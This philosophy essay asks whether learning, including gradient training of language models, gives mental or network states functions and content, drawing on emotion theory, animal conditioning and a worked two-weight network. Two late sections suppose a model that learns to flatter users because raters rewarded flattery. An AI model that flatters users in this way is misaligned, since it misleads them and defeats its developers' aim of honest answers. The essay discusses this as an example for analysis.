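Old functions don't always last. A penguin's wings, for example, descend from wings that had the function of flying, but they no longer have it. Within one person's life, though, the inherited mechanism of anger has no time to lose its function, and a jealous woman presumably still gets angry about insults. So Prinz is probably right that the old content would remain. Jealousy can then be partly accurate. If a couple have separated in all but name and the husband finds someone else, his wife's jealousy may correctly represent him as unfaithful but wrongly represent him as having demeaned her. That seems acceptable, since people sometimes say they are jealous but have no right to be angry.

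It is less clear how to count calibration files. For most people, infidelity is a kind of demeaning offence. If signs of infidelity, such as the perfume and the late meetings, have joined anger's original file, that file still tracks offences, and jealousy is just anger with some new triggers. The signs change the content only if they form a file of their own. But Prinz defines a file partly by the bodily response its members set off, and the two files would set off much the same response, so he needs another way to tell one large file from two smaller ones.

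The same problem arises for the bitten child. Suppose she also comes to be frightened by the smell of wet fur, a lead hanging in a hallway and a "beware of the dog" sign. Together these things track dogs. If they form a separate file, then her fear represents dogs, by the same reasoning on which jealousy represents infidelity. If they have joined snakes and loud noises in fear's original file, her fear still represents danger.

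Memory research might help. Suppose the woman learns that the perfume came from a shop assistant, and this also calms her about the late meetings but not about her colleague's insults. That would be some evidence that her memories of the perfume and the late meetings are stored together. We would still need an argument to get from how her memories are grouped to what her feeling represents.

On Prinz's own view, a feeling represents what it tracks only if it also has the function of detecting it. Othello's jealousy shows why this matters. In an earlier entry on emotion for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa describes how Iago makes Othello jealous by directing his attention to his wife's friendship with Cassio and to a lost handkerchief, and letting him conclude that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so these triggers don't track infidelity, yet Othello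 is jealous and wrong about her. Prinz could answer that Othello's file contains the thought that his wife has been unfaithful, which is about infidelity whether or not it is true. But then the feeling gets its content from the thought, not from what the file tracks. Or Prinz could say that the file has the function of detecting infidelity even when it fails, but then he must explain how learning gave it that function.

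Jealousy may also be a poor example of recalibration because natural selection may have produced it as a separate emotion, in which case it never had to take over the content of anger. *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions* (2023) includes jealousy among the topics that evolutionary psychologists approach by asking what problems our ancestors faced. The textbook chapter *Infant Emotions* mentions some indication that babies feel jealous at six months, long before they could judge that anyone has been unfaithful. Jealousy over a parent's attention may not be the same emotion as romantic jealousy, but this evidence fits badly with the idea that all jealousy starts with a judgement about a lover.

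Prinz offers some evidence that jealousy borrows from simpler emotions. In an informal pilot study, he asked people to read a story about an unfaithful lover and rate how well photographs of faces went with it, and they typically gave high ratings to the angry, sad and disgusted faces. He also cites a questionnaire that Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott gave to about three thousand people in 37 countries, in which 28.1 per cent associated guilt with a lump in the throat and 34.2 per cent associated shame with a faster heartbeat. These results suggest that complex emotions involve the body, as his theory requires, but they don't show that any emotion's content has changed. An evolved jealousy could produce the same faces, and so could ordinary anger and sadness with new triggers.

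### Learning an emotion's first content

For Prinz, evolution gives an emotion its first content and learning may add another. De Sousa gives early learning a larger role. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that we learn the stories typical of each emotion from "paradigm scenarios", which come first from a small child's daily life and later from stories, art and the surrounding culture. A scenario includes a type of situation, which supplies the emotion's characteristic objects, and a set of normal responses to that situation. Both biology and culture help to determine what is normal. Once we have learned the scenarios, we interpret new situations through them.

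If paradigm scenarios fix an emotion's formal object, a child learns what fear is about by being in frightening situations while other people respond in recognisable ways. She does not start with a fear of danger and then learn which things are dangerous. De Sousa sees a difficulty here, which is that an emotion is appropriate to its own paradigm scenario by definition, because the scenario "in effect calibrates the emotional repertoire". Suppose a child's parents panic whenever a harmless dog comes near, and she learns fear from them. If those episodes are her paradigm, it seems that her fear of harmless dogs can't be mistaken.

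De Sousa could reply that the scenario belongs to a type of situation, a threat to one's safety, and that her parents' panics were bad examples of that type. This is sensible, but one event belongs to many types. The bite was an encounter with a dog, an injury by an animal and a surprise on the pavement, so something besides the event has to determine which type is relevant. Biology may do so, since small children are disposed to be frightened by some things and not others, but then less of the formal object comes from learning. The bitten child had also been frightened many times before, so the bite was not the scenario from which she first learned fear.

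De Sousa's view allows more easily than Prinz's for an emotion with no evolved ancestor, because a culture could teach both a new kind of situation and a new response to it. Prinz thinks that non-basic emotions always take over or blend emotions we already have, because people can consciously feel every emotion and these feelings seem to be only feelings of bodily changes. This is a reason to expect a new emotion to involve the body, but not to borrow its bodily pattern from an old one. A community might use breathing exercises and ritual to train its children to respond to a broken promise with slow breaths, cold hands and a stiff neck, a combination that belongs to no evolved emotion. If this response guided how they dealt with people who break promises, it might represent broken promises, and it would not have inherited any content from an older emotion.

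### A gentle dog

Suppose the bitten child is frightened by the bark of the old, nearly blind dog behind the gate. On Prinz's account, a recalibrated emotion keeps its old content, so her fear misrepresents the dog as dangerous even if it has also come to represent dogs. The only open question is whether her fear also correctly represents that there is a dog.

There is good reason to doubt that her fear represents the dog, because her hearing and thoughts already do. Prinz himself holds that sadness does not represent the particular event someone is sad about, because another mental state does. The same reasoning counts against the claim that recalibration gives jealousy a new content. The woman's thought and anger together mean something like "he has been unfaithful, and what an insult!", but the thought represents the infidelity and the anger represents only the offence, so her anger need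 not have changed its content.

This reasoning works only when there is an accompanying thought. Suppose the woman smells the perfume and feels a pang before she realises what the perfume might mean. If the pang makes her check her husband's phone, it is guiding her in a way that suits infidelity rather than offences in general, and nothing else in her mind represents infidelity yet. Similarly, a faint smell might frighten the child before she recognises it as a dog's. If she then looked for a dog in particular, and not just any threat, that would be some reason to say that her fear represents dogs.

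The way her fear changes would be better evidence. Suppose she spends a summer with the gentle dog and stops fearing it, though strange dogs still frighten her. The gentle dog is still a dog, but she now has evidence that it won't hurt her, so her fear was tracking danger. If she met a hundred gentle dogs and her fear never weakened, it might still represent danger rather than dogs. Her fear may be stuck, just as a fuel gauge can be stuck at "empty" and still represent fuel.

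To show that her fear represents dogs, we would have to find that experience corrects it when there is no dog. For instance, she might soon stop fearing barking on the television but keep fearing gentle dogs, however many she met. Neither can hurt her, so if learning corrected only her fear of the barking, it would be adjusting her fear to the presence of dogs and not to the risk of a bite.

### What monkeys learn from frightened monkeys

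Several experiments on learned fear bear on what fear represents, though they were not designed to settle the question. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) studied 22 monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and had no experience of snakes. They filmed two other monkeys that were terrified of a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the films so that the same display of terror seemed to be directed at either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Some of the 22 monkeys watched the snake version and the rest watched the flower version. Each monkey had twelve viewing sessions over three to four weeks.

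Before and after the sessions, the researchers put food behind the toy snakes or the flowers and timed how long each monkey took to reach over them. They also counted signs of disturbance, such as grimacing, clutching the cage and raised fur. Before the sessions, all the monkeys reached quickly. After them, the monkeys that had watched the snake films took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a wooden block, and showed more signs of disturbance at the snake. Those that had watched the flower films still reached quickly over the flowers.

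In a second experiment with 20 monkeys, Cook and Mineka used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. The monkeys learned from the films to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit, and those that had seen another monkey terrified of the rabbit became slightly calmer around it. In related work, monkeys learned about as well from flowers as from toy snakes when these signaled a food reward, so the flowers had not simply been too dull to notice.

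The monkeys that learned to fear snakes had acquired a new trigger. They were disturbed in the ways frightened monkeys usually are, and they had learned the fear from another monkey's terror, which is normally a sign of danger. No snake had ever hurt them, and the toy snakes were harmless. It is natural to say that they mistakenly came to treat the toys as dangerous. The flower films produced no new fear, so they are no evidence about what such a fear would represent. They do show that monkeys don't learn to fear just anything that other monkeys seem to fear.

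This selectivity fits the proposal in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) that we have a single evolved system both for fear and for learning what to fear. Ohman and Mineka suggest that threats from our evolutionary past activate this system most readily, that it works automatically and mostly outside conscious control, and that it depends on brain circuits centred on the amygdala. If one system produces both inherited and learned fears, it is simplest to suppose that they have the same content. But that content need not be danger, because the system could have evolved to respond to a list of appearances that learning can extend.

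An older experiment helps us choose between these options. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports that Mineka and Cook let some monkeys watch a calm monkey with a snake before watching a frightened one. These monkeys acquired less fear of snakes, or none. They had seen snakes both times, so the snakes' appearance alone doesn't explain the result. Their learning depended on evidence about whether snakes were safe.

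Monkeys may not have to learn to fear snakes. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* cites several reports that monkeys bred in captivity feared real or fake snakes without having met one. In Cook and Mineka's study, though, the monkeys reached over the toy snakes quickly at first. Individual monkeys may differ, or some tests may reveal a weak fear more easily than others. If the films only strengthened an existing link, the monkeys learned even less than it appears, and there is even less reason to think that the content of their fear changed.

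People can also learn to fear their own bodily sensations. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes questionnaires in which people with panic disorder recalled more often than healthy people that they had seen others react fearfully to such sensations when they were young, though these memories may not be accurate. If someone fears that her racing heart means a heart attack, the racing heart both triggers her fear and is one of the changes through which, on Prinz's theory, she feels it. Her fear still represents danger. If it represented only a racing heart, it would be accurate every time, and she could not have false alarms.

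### Babies at the edge of a drop

In 1985 James Sorce, Robert Emde, Joseph Campos and Mary Klinnert tested whether one-year-olds use their mothers' faces to judge a drop. The babies crawled towards what looked like a 30-centimetre drop under a sheet of safety glass, while their mothers stood on the far side and posed an expression. *Infant Emotions* reports that about 75 per cent of the babies crossed when the mother looked joyful or interested, 33 per cent when she looked sad, 6 per cent when she looked angry and none when she looked afraid. *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from the research institute I-LABS, reports that when researchers made the drop only a few centimetres deep, nearly three-quarters of the babies did not look to the adult, and those who did crossed even if they saw a fearful face.

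The famous result is weaker evidence than it seems. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) point out in *Decisions at the Brink* that 11 of the 17 babies who saw a fearful face moved out over the edge before turning back, and would have fallen without the glass. About 40 per cent of the babies did not finish the experiment, and each of the others had only one trial. The researchers measured whether the babies crossed, not whether they were afraid. The angry face stopped almost as many babies as the fearful one, which suggests that some may have felt forbidden to cross, or just upset.

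Even if the fearful face did frighten the babies, it gave them information about this particular drop. A single trial can't show that they had acquired a lasting trigger, let alone an emotion with new content. Karasik and colleagues describe later studies with real slopes, which are more informative because the researchers first worked out how steep a slope each baby could manage. Experienced 18-month-old walkers ignored their mothers' advice on slopes that were clearly safe or clearly risky, and followed it only on slopes at the limit of their ability. When the researchers put them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, which changed the risk of falling on a shallow slope but not how the slope looked, they began to follow the advice on shallow slopes too.

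Babies apparently have to learn about this risk separately for each way of moving. In an earlier study, one-year-olds who had just started to walk stepped over the edge of a 90-centimetre drop on half of their trials, while experienced crawlers of the same age refused risky drops. In a later study of 30 babies, Karasik and colleagues also found that new walkers fell while trying to walk over drops that were too high to walk down. When new walkers become cautious, they seem to have learned what is dangerous for someone who walks. Their caution may not involve fear, but if it does, the fear seems to track danger as a relation between a body and its surroundings.

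### When the shocks stop

Researchers also study the classical conditioning of fear in people, usually with a light or a picture as the neutral stimulus. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* lists loud noises, recordings of a woman screaming and blasts of air to the larynx as alternatives to electric shock. After several pairings with something unpleasant, the neutral stimulus alone makes people startle more strongly or sweat slightly. When researchers then present it repeatedly on its own, the reaction usually fades, which is called extinction.

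Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) describe evidence that learned fear of pictures of snakes and angry faces resists extinction, while learned fear of pictures of flowers and happy faces disappears quickly. Cook and Mineka advise some caution about earlier experiments of this kind, because some attempts to repeat them failed and because the sweating they measured may reflect attention rather than fear. What participants have already heard about snakes may also affect the results.

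The flowers are the more useful case for deciding what learned fear represents. When the shocks stop, the flowers are still on the screen. If the people had acquired a state that represented flowers, it would still be correct, and there would be no reason for it to fade. Fading makes sense if the state represented an approaching shock, or danger more generally.

By the same reasoning, a fear of snakes that persists after the shocks have stopped might seem to represent snakes, but it may persist because false alarms did our ancestors so little harm that they benefited from losing the fear slowly, as with the vervets' eagle calls. This is a reasonable guess about the past that the extinction experiments don't test. The experiments do count against the idea that pairing something with a shock is enough to make it part of what fear represents.

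### What a change of content would look like

None of these experiments shows recalibration. Each made a stimulus a sign of harm, or of another creature's fear, and then tested for the usual fear response. This design can show that fear has a new trigger, but it cannot show that fear has new content, because the stimulus and danger occur together during learning.

One of the experiments Prinz suggests would test whether people express more contempt for political speeches while smelling something foul. If they did, that would suggest that contempt contains disgust, and it would support the claim that complex emotions share bodily states with simpler ones. But the result would fit equally well with disgust that has a new trigger and the same content.

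A better experiment would separate the old theme from the new one. Researchers could train people to feel uneasy about forged paintings by giving them a mild shock after each forgery, then stop the shocks and pay them for rejecting forgeries. The unease would still help one group pick out forgeries, but the researchers would change the other group's pictures so that it no longer helped. If the unease lasted in the first group and faded in the second, danger could not explain the difference, because neither group was still getting shocks. The unease would have lasted because it helped people detect forgeries.

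The unease would also have to lead the people to reject a forgery before they could say what was wrong with it. Otherwise the rejection might be due entirely to a thought about forgery, just as jealous behavior might be due entirely to the thought of infidelity. The unease would have to involve the same bodily changes as fear, or critics could say that the training had produced a new state instead of giving an old one new content.

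If all this happened, Prinz would say that the people's unease represented both danger and forgery, and so misrepresented danger whenever it correctly represented a forgery. That is harder to accept than the double content of jealousy, because infidelity and insult usually go together, whereas danger and forgery do not. It might be more natural to say that the feeling no longer represents danger when it occurs in front of a painting. Prinz could reply that the same feeling still warns these people about dogs and cliffs. Researchers could decide between the two descriptions by checking whether the unease still made people ready to escape. If people leaned closer to a forgery to examine the brushwork, and showed no sign of wanting to get away, there would be little reason to say that their unease still represented danger.

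## Does gradient training confer functions?

The forgery experiment would start with people who can already feel uneasy. A neural network usually starts with random weights, so training has no inherited emotion to redirect. If the network's internal states have functions, those functions must come from training or from the people who build and use it. A network small enough to work through by hand makes it easier to see what training could contribute.

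### A network with two weights

Suppose a network predicts from an object's colour whether the object is food, in a world like the rat's cage, where red things are edible and blue things are not. The input r is 1 when the object is red and 0 otherwise, and the input b does the same for blue. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

y = w_r·r + w_b·b

The output y should match a target t, which is 1 for food and 0 for anything else. The error is ½(y − t)², which is zero when y equals t and grows as y gets further from t.

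Both weights start at 0.5. When a red object appears, the output is 0.5, which is too low. The training program calculates how the error would change as the red weight increased. The slope is (y − t)·r, or −0.5, so a larger weight would lower the error. The program subtracts 0.4 times the slope, and the red weight rises to 0.7. The blue weight stays the same because its input was 0. When a blue object then appears, the output is again 0.5 but the target is 0, and the same calculation lowers the blue weight to 0.3.

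| Trials of each colour | Red weight | Blue weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

In these trials neither weight affects the other, so the red weight would have taken the same values if there had been no blue objects. But when an object is both red and blue, the output is the sum of the two weights, and the program corrects both using the same error. Suppose two-coloured objects are edible, the red weight has already reached 1 and the blue weight is 0. The output is right, so there is no error, and the blue weight stays at 0 however often blue now accompanies food. If both weights had started at 0, each would have risen to about 0.5.

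### Is this selection?

Some writers describe training as a kind of selection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein call it artificial selection because weights that reduce error are more likely to survive. They conclude that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing error. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation that selection needs, and training as the force that amplifies useful patterns among them.

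Selection normally requires rivals, which are hard to find in the worked example. The program calculated that a larger weight would help, so it raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.7. It never tried 0.3, for instance, to see whether that would do worse. In natural selection, by contrast, the worse variants have to exist and fail. A large network does start with some variety, since a few units will happen to respond slightly to something useful, and training can strengthen those. But training also reshapes the units, so the finished ones may look nothing like the original ones.

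Garson's condition requires rivals to affect one another through a common resource. Separate trials with red and blue objects don't meet it, but trials with two-coloured objects arguably do, because the more of the food the red weight already predicts, the less error remains to raise the blue weight. Large networks would nearly always meet the condition in this way, since almost every output depends on many weights at once. But then two small networks could have identical weights, and those weights would have functions only in a network trained on two-coloured objects. The same difficulty arose for the two rats that learned the same thing from the same meals.

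Gradient training is cumulative, because each step starts from the result of the last one. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses an example from Richard Dawkins to show how much difference this makes. A lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. At one random guess a second, finding the right phrase would take about 10²⁵ years, but it takes about ten minutes if each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter.

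This example has only one lock, and nothing in it reproduces, so Arthur argues that selection doesn't need a population. It does need features that vary randomly, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity that each state tends to last about as long as the one before it. These conditions exclude the rocks on the beach, because nothing produces new variants of them.

Arthur applies these conditions to neural networks and finds that gradient training meets them. The worked example meets two of the three. The red weight moved by 0.2 on its first trial but by less than 0.03 on its fifth, so values close to the right answer last longer. Each value is also fairly close to the one before. But nothing in the worked example varies randomly. In real training, the program usually picks its training examples at random, but the slope still sets the direction of each step. Arthur accepts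 that the variation is biased and replies that it is also biased in selective breeding, which still meets the usual conditions for selection.

Breeding is too unlike gradient training to settle whether training confers functions. A breeder chooses among puppies that already exist. Gradient training is more like a breeder who works out from a single dog which changes to its genes would make it faster, and then makes them. We could call that selection, but it lacks the trial and error that made selection a plausible source of functions in the rat.

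Developers also often train several versions of a network and keep the one that performs best. This is selection in the ordinary sense, but with only a handful of versions to choose from, it can explain very few of the features inside the network they keep.

### Feedback without rivals

If functions require selection among real rivals, gradient training probably doesn't confer them. But Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes stabilised functions, which can come from feedback without any rivals. Shea also counts learning from near misses as a source of these functions. This suits gradient training, because the output is rarely exactly right and the program adjusts the weights according to how far off it was.

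One objection is that the slope shows what a change would do, not what it has done. The red weight rose to 0.7 before a weight of 0.7 had produced any output, much as the octopus's retreat synapse survived before the octopus had ever retreated. But from the second red trial onwards, the weight's actual output affects how it changes. A weight of 0.7 gives an output only 0.3 below the target, so the next step is smaller, and near 1 the weight almost stops changing because its output is almost right. If someone reset it to 0.2 halfway through training, the next few red objects would raise it again. The weight is therefore close to 1 because of what it does at that value, which is also true of the rat's surviving synapse but not of a hard rock.

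Shea applies the same reasoning to machines. In one example, a simple machine moves along a line and stops at a point determined by an internal setting. The setting changes at random until the machine happens to stop at a power source, where recharging locks the setting in place. Reaching the power source has then become one of the machine's functions through learning. Shea also considers a machine that an earthquake assembles by chance in an engineer's workshop. Like the swamp rat, it acquires functions once it has had time to interact with its surroundings.

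On Shea's account, representation also requires flexibility. The two-weight network gives one fixed response to each colour, so its weights probably represent nothing, even though they have the function of producing correct predictions. A language model comes closer to meeting this requirement, since it can give the same answer to a question worded in many different ways.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that teleosemantics explains what states represent in a system that already produces and uses them in an organised way, and was never meant to explain how that organisation arises. At the start of training, a network's later layers (groups of units) do nothing useful with the results they receive from earlier ones, so an account of functions can apply only once training has built some organisation. But it can explain what the resulting parts are for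 without explaining how training built them, just as we can explain what hearts are for without explaining how embryos build them.

### The same rule in animal learning

In the worked example, the change in the red weight on each trial is 0.4·r·(t − y). In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed essentially the same rule for classical conditioning. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, writes the change in the strength of an animal's associations as

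ΔV = αβ·xᵀ(λ − xV)

Here x lists how strongly each signal is present, V lists the strengths of the associations, and λ is the size of the outcome, such as a bite. The transpose ᵀ only makes the formula give one change for each signal. α reflects how noticeable the signals are, and β is how fast the animal learns about that outcome. With V as the weights, λ as the target and αβ as the step size, this is the rule that trained the small network.

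The agreement is partly a coincidence. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the rule in 1960 for training simple networks, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in 1981 that it was the same as Rescorla and Wagner's. According to *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020), Rescorla and Wagner had worked almost completely independently. They started from a theory by Clark Hull, in which an animal learns about each signal separately. Their main change, making learning depend on the combined strength of all the signals present, made their rule effectively identical to Widrow and Hoff's.

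The combined strength explains blocking, which Leon Kamin described in 1969. An animal that already expects an outcome from one signal learns little about a second signal that later accompanies the first. The two-coloured objects had the same effect on the blue weight. Qiao shows that the rule reduces learning about the second signal by a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^p, where α is now the whole step size and p is the number of earlier trials with the first signal alone. With a step size of 0.4 and five earlier trials starting from zero, the reduction is about 92 per cent. A rule that strengthens a connection whenever two things occur together predicts no reduction.

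Blocking casts doubt on Garson and Papineau's claim that classical conditioning, such as the bitten child's, involves no feedback loop. The Rescorla–Wagner rule describes such a loop, in which an association produces a prediction and changes only when that prediction is wrong. Garson and Papineau themselves appeal to a similar prediction error when they explain operant conditioning, since they describe dopamine as a signal of unexpected rewards.

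They could reply that the rat's loop includes an effect on the world, because feeding gets it food, whereas expecting a bite neither causes nor prevents one. It's not obvious why this difference should matter for representation. If an association's role is to predict, a correct prediction is the relevant kind of success, whether or not the animal can affect the outcome.

After a single bite, the child's new association has not yet predicted anything, so it still has at most a derived function. But suppose she then hears dogs bark for a year and only a few bite. The strength of her association now depends partly on how its earlier predictions turned out. It could then have a learned function even if she has never crossed the road to avoid a dog. This claim goes slightly further than Shea, who ascribes stabilised functions to the outputs of whole systems and not to their parts. This complication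 doesn't arise for a language model, because its predictions are its outputs.

The rule is not a complete account of how animals learn. It implies that repeating a signal without the outcome erases the association, but an animal's extinguished response can return after a while, or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned. Dawson (2008) also shows that a simple network and the Rescorla–Wagner model, though formally equivalent, can predict different results in some experiments because they differ as algorithms. The match is exact only for simple networks. A language model has many layers, and its training program must calculate how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error. Still, blocking suggests that what an animal already predicts affects what it learns next, whatever the exact rule.

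### Predicting text and earning rewards

Braun's (2020) university lecture *Rescorla-Wagner rule* distinguishes classical from operant conditioning by whether an animal learns to expect an outcome passively or to bring it about. By this standard, pretraining resembles classical conditioning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the training program compares these probabilities with the fragment that follows. The text already exists, so the model's prediction cannot affect what comes next, just as a dog's expectation of food does not cause the food to arrive.

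A dog responds to food and benefits from it before learning to associate a bell with it. An untrained language model has no such response to any piece of text, and no text benefits or harms it. The model also lacks the evolved learning mechanism that, according to Garson and Papineau, gives the dog's association its function. If pretraining gives the model's features functions, those functions must come from feedback on its predictions or from its designers.

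Reinforcement learning, which fine-tunes a model using rewards, is more like operant conditioning. The model writes an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the outcome now depends on what the model did. There is often real competition too, because developers can have the model write several answers to one question and reinforce those that score above average. But the competitors are answers, and the program still changes the weights by calculating gradients. Selection therefore still describes what happens to the model's behaviour better than what happens inside the model.

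The comparison between training a network and training a rat with food also fails because food keeps the rat alive, while a reward in training is only a number the program uses to adjust the weights. On Shea's account, this difference does not prevent learning from conferring functions. People in an experiment may learn to press a different key for each of two pictures because they earn points for doing so. The points explain the habit, and we can say what the key presses are for without first explaining why people care about points.

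Whether a learner makes its own changes seems to matter little to whether learning confers functions. A rat's brain changes its own synapses, while a separate program changes a language model's weights. But suppose a rat lost the ability to strengthen its synapses, and an implant did it instead, following the same rule in response to the same meals. It would be odd to say that what the rat learned from then on had no function. A bigger difference is that a rat keeps learning throughout its life, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed once people start using it. The model's features keep whatever functions training gave them, but feedback no longer corrects them when circumstances change.

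Developers also fine-tune models on examples of good answers. Although this looks more like imitation, it does provide feedback, because the training program measures how far the model's output is from each example and corrects the weights accordingly. It therefore differs from copying a behaviour without any feedback, which Shea notes does not confer a function through feedback-based learning.

### What training leaves without a function

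Even if gradient training can confer functions, it doesn't confer them on everything in a trained network. Suppose the small network also has an input for green objects, but no green object appears in training. The green weight stays at its starting value of 0.5, so if someone later shows the network a green object, its output will be 0.5. That output has no function, because the weight is only left over from the start of training, even though the output looks like a guess that green things are food about half the time.

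Other by-products do change during training. Suppose the red weight also controls the brightness of a lamp that the training program ignores. As the weight rises, the lamp shines more brightly at red objects. Its brightness correlates with food and results from training, but it never helped to lower the error. Shea denies that such side effects have functions, even when they regularly accompany something useful, just as the heart's thumping has no function. The random choice of training examples can also change weights without affecting the error. Arthur excludes random changes in a population's genes for the same reason, since no variant tends to outlast the others.

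Sometimes several weights share a function that none of them has alone. If every object is edible and has both red and blue on it, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the right output, and so do weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Training would correct any pair that did not add up to 1, but it does not explain why the network has one of these pairs rather than the other. The function of producing the right output therefore belongs to the pair. In large networks, researchers should expect to find some functions in patterns of activity across many units rather than in single weights.

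A pattern in a language model that resembles an emotion such as fear might have lowered the error during training by helping the model predict what a frightened character would do next, or it might only have accompanied other features that did so. Researchers can remove a feature from a finished model and see whether its predictions get worse, but this shows only that the feature helps now. To show that training kept the feature because it helped, they would also need to test copies of the model saved earlier in training.

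### Functions from designers

A follower of Millikan might say that a network's functions come from the people who designed it. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay, describes the chain this would involve: gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. The essay does not treat the chain as necessary for meaning, but anyone who thinks that all functions go back to natural selection could use it to explain how a network gets derived functions without deciding whether training counts as selection.

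Appealing to design works well for whole systems. A hammer is for hitting nails because somebody made it for that, and a chatbot may be for answering questions for the same reason. A designed function can even conflict with any function that feedback would produce. Shea's example is a robot built to find a power source and then use the energy to blow itself up. He counts this as a function of the robot, but sets such functions aside when explaining where representation comes from in the first place, because they depend on what the designer was already thinking.

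This view has more trouble with individual features, because nobody designed them. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman discusses networks whose engineers do not understand their inner workings. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argues that the components of such networks cannot get functions from the engineers' intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do.

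The engineers do, however, intend gradient training to produce whatever components will lower the error. A component nobody foresaw could therefore get its function from the training method that produced it, just as the chameleon's unusual yellow gets its function from what produced it.

This is a reasonable answer to Hurshman, but it makes designers less important. Their general intention is the same for every component in the network, so it cannot explain why one component has the function of detecting red things and another has the function of detecting blue things. Designers may be needed for a component to have any function, but which function it has depends on how it helped to lower the error during training.

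The two accounts would disagree about a network and training program that came together by chance in Shea's earthquake. If functions must come from designers, the network's red weight has none, even after a thousand trials. This is as hard to accept as the claim that the swamp rat's learned states represent nothing. The accounts also disagree when designers want one thing and training rewards another. Suppose engineers want honest answers, but raters prefer flattering ones, and the model develops a feature that detects what a user would like to hear. The engineers' intentions give this feature no function and don't explain why the model flatters people. The training history does explain it, because the feature developed by leading to high ratings.

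### Functions from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) gives a different answer from Hurshman's. It proposes replacing etiological functions, which come from a thing's history, with what it calls deployment functions. An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A component's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function. So a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict text, and the components that help it answer have functions too.

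The proposal's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted the concrete to last, and the minerals contribute to that. On this proposal, forming the structures is therefore a function of the minerals, and engineers can likewise give functions to components they know nothing about.

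*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that deployment functions, like functions from training, allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. If a component is supposed to carry information about something and fails to, it misrepresents that thing. The paper also argues that deployment functions better suit researchers who study the insides of AI models, because these researchers mostly want to know how components contribute to the tasks people use the models for now. What the components did during training may be different, and often interests them less.

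The Roman concrete example is less decisive than it looks. If Roman builders kept using their recipe because earlier harbour walls had survived, then the minerals are in later walls partly because of what they did in earlier ones. That history of success could give the minerals a function without anyone intending it. A clearer test would be the first wall anyone built from the recipe. It is natural to say that the minerals already made that wall suit its purpose, but less natural to say that their function was to form plates.

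Deployment functions are also a poor guide to some of the features that researchers most want to understand. The proposal mentions predicting how models will fail and reducing harmful behaviour. But a feature that makes a model flatter its users does not help it give honest answers. If people use the model for honest answers, the feature has no deployment function, and on this view it seems to represent nothing. Yet researchers who want to stop the flattery would probably need to know that the feature tracks what the user would like to hear. A defender could say that such features represent things in some other way, but then deployment functions would not fully explain how features represent things.

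People can also use the same model in different ways. One person might ask a chatbot for a frightening story while another asks it for medical advice. A feature could then have a different function, and so perhaps different content, in each conversation. This may be acceptable for a tool, since a spoon can be for stirring in one kitchen and for opening tins in another. It is harder to accept for a state that is supposed to explain what the model does, because the feature's causes and effects inside the model might be the same in both conversations.

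The proposal is most convincing when people use a trained system for something its training did not prepare it for. A component that happens to help with the new task might then have a function for its users that training never gave it. It can have this function alongside the one it got from training, just as a guard dog's bark can have a function for its owner and an older one among dogs. But the proposal leaves open whether learning alone can confer functions. The bitten child is not a system that anyone deploys, and her fear of barking would need a function even if it were no use to anyone else.

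## Do trained states represent the world, the text or people's beliefs?

Suppose training does give functions to some of a language model's internal states. A woman tells a chatbot that her kitchen smells of rotten eggs and that something is hissing behind the cooker. The model then shows a pattern of internal activity that also occurs when users describe a child on a window ledge or a mouthful of bleach. The pattern makes advice about getting to safety more likely, and the chatbot tells the woman to go outside without touching the light switches and phone the gas company from there.

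The pattern might represent danger, only talk of danger (words that usually appear near words like "emergency" and "evacuate"), or what people take to be dangerous. The woman's message fits all three, because her kitchen is dangerous, people would say so, and she uses the usual words.

Two other messages are more useful. In one, a boy who has smelt nothing jokingly types the same words. In the other, a man reports a leak from a new fridge whose gas is harmless, although nearly everyone believes it is poisonous. Suppose the pattern appears both times. It is mistaken both times if it represents danger, right both times if it represents talk of danger, and right at least about the fridge if it represents what people take to be dangerous.

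### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more entries. Language models work with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but a model that learns only from text seems to face the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such a model's vectors can still have meaning of their own.

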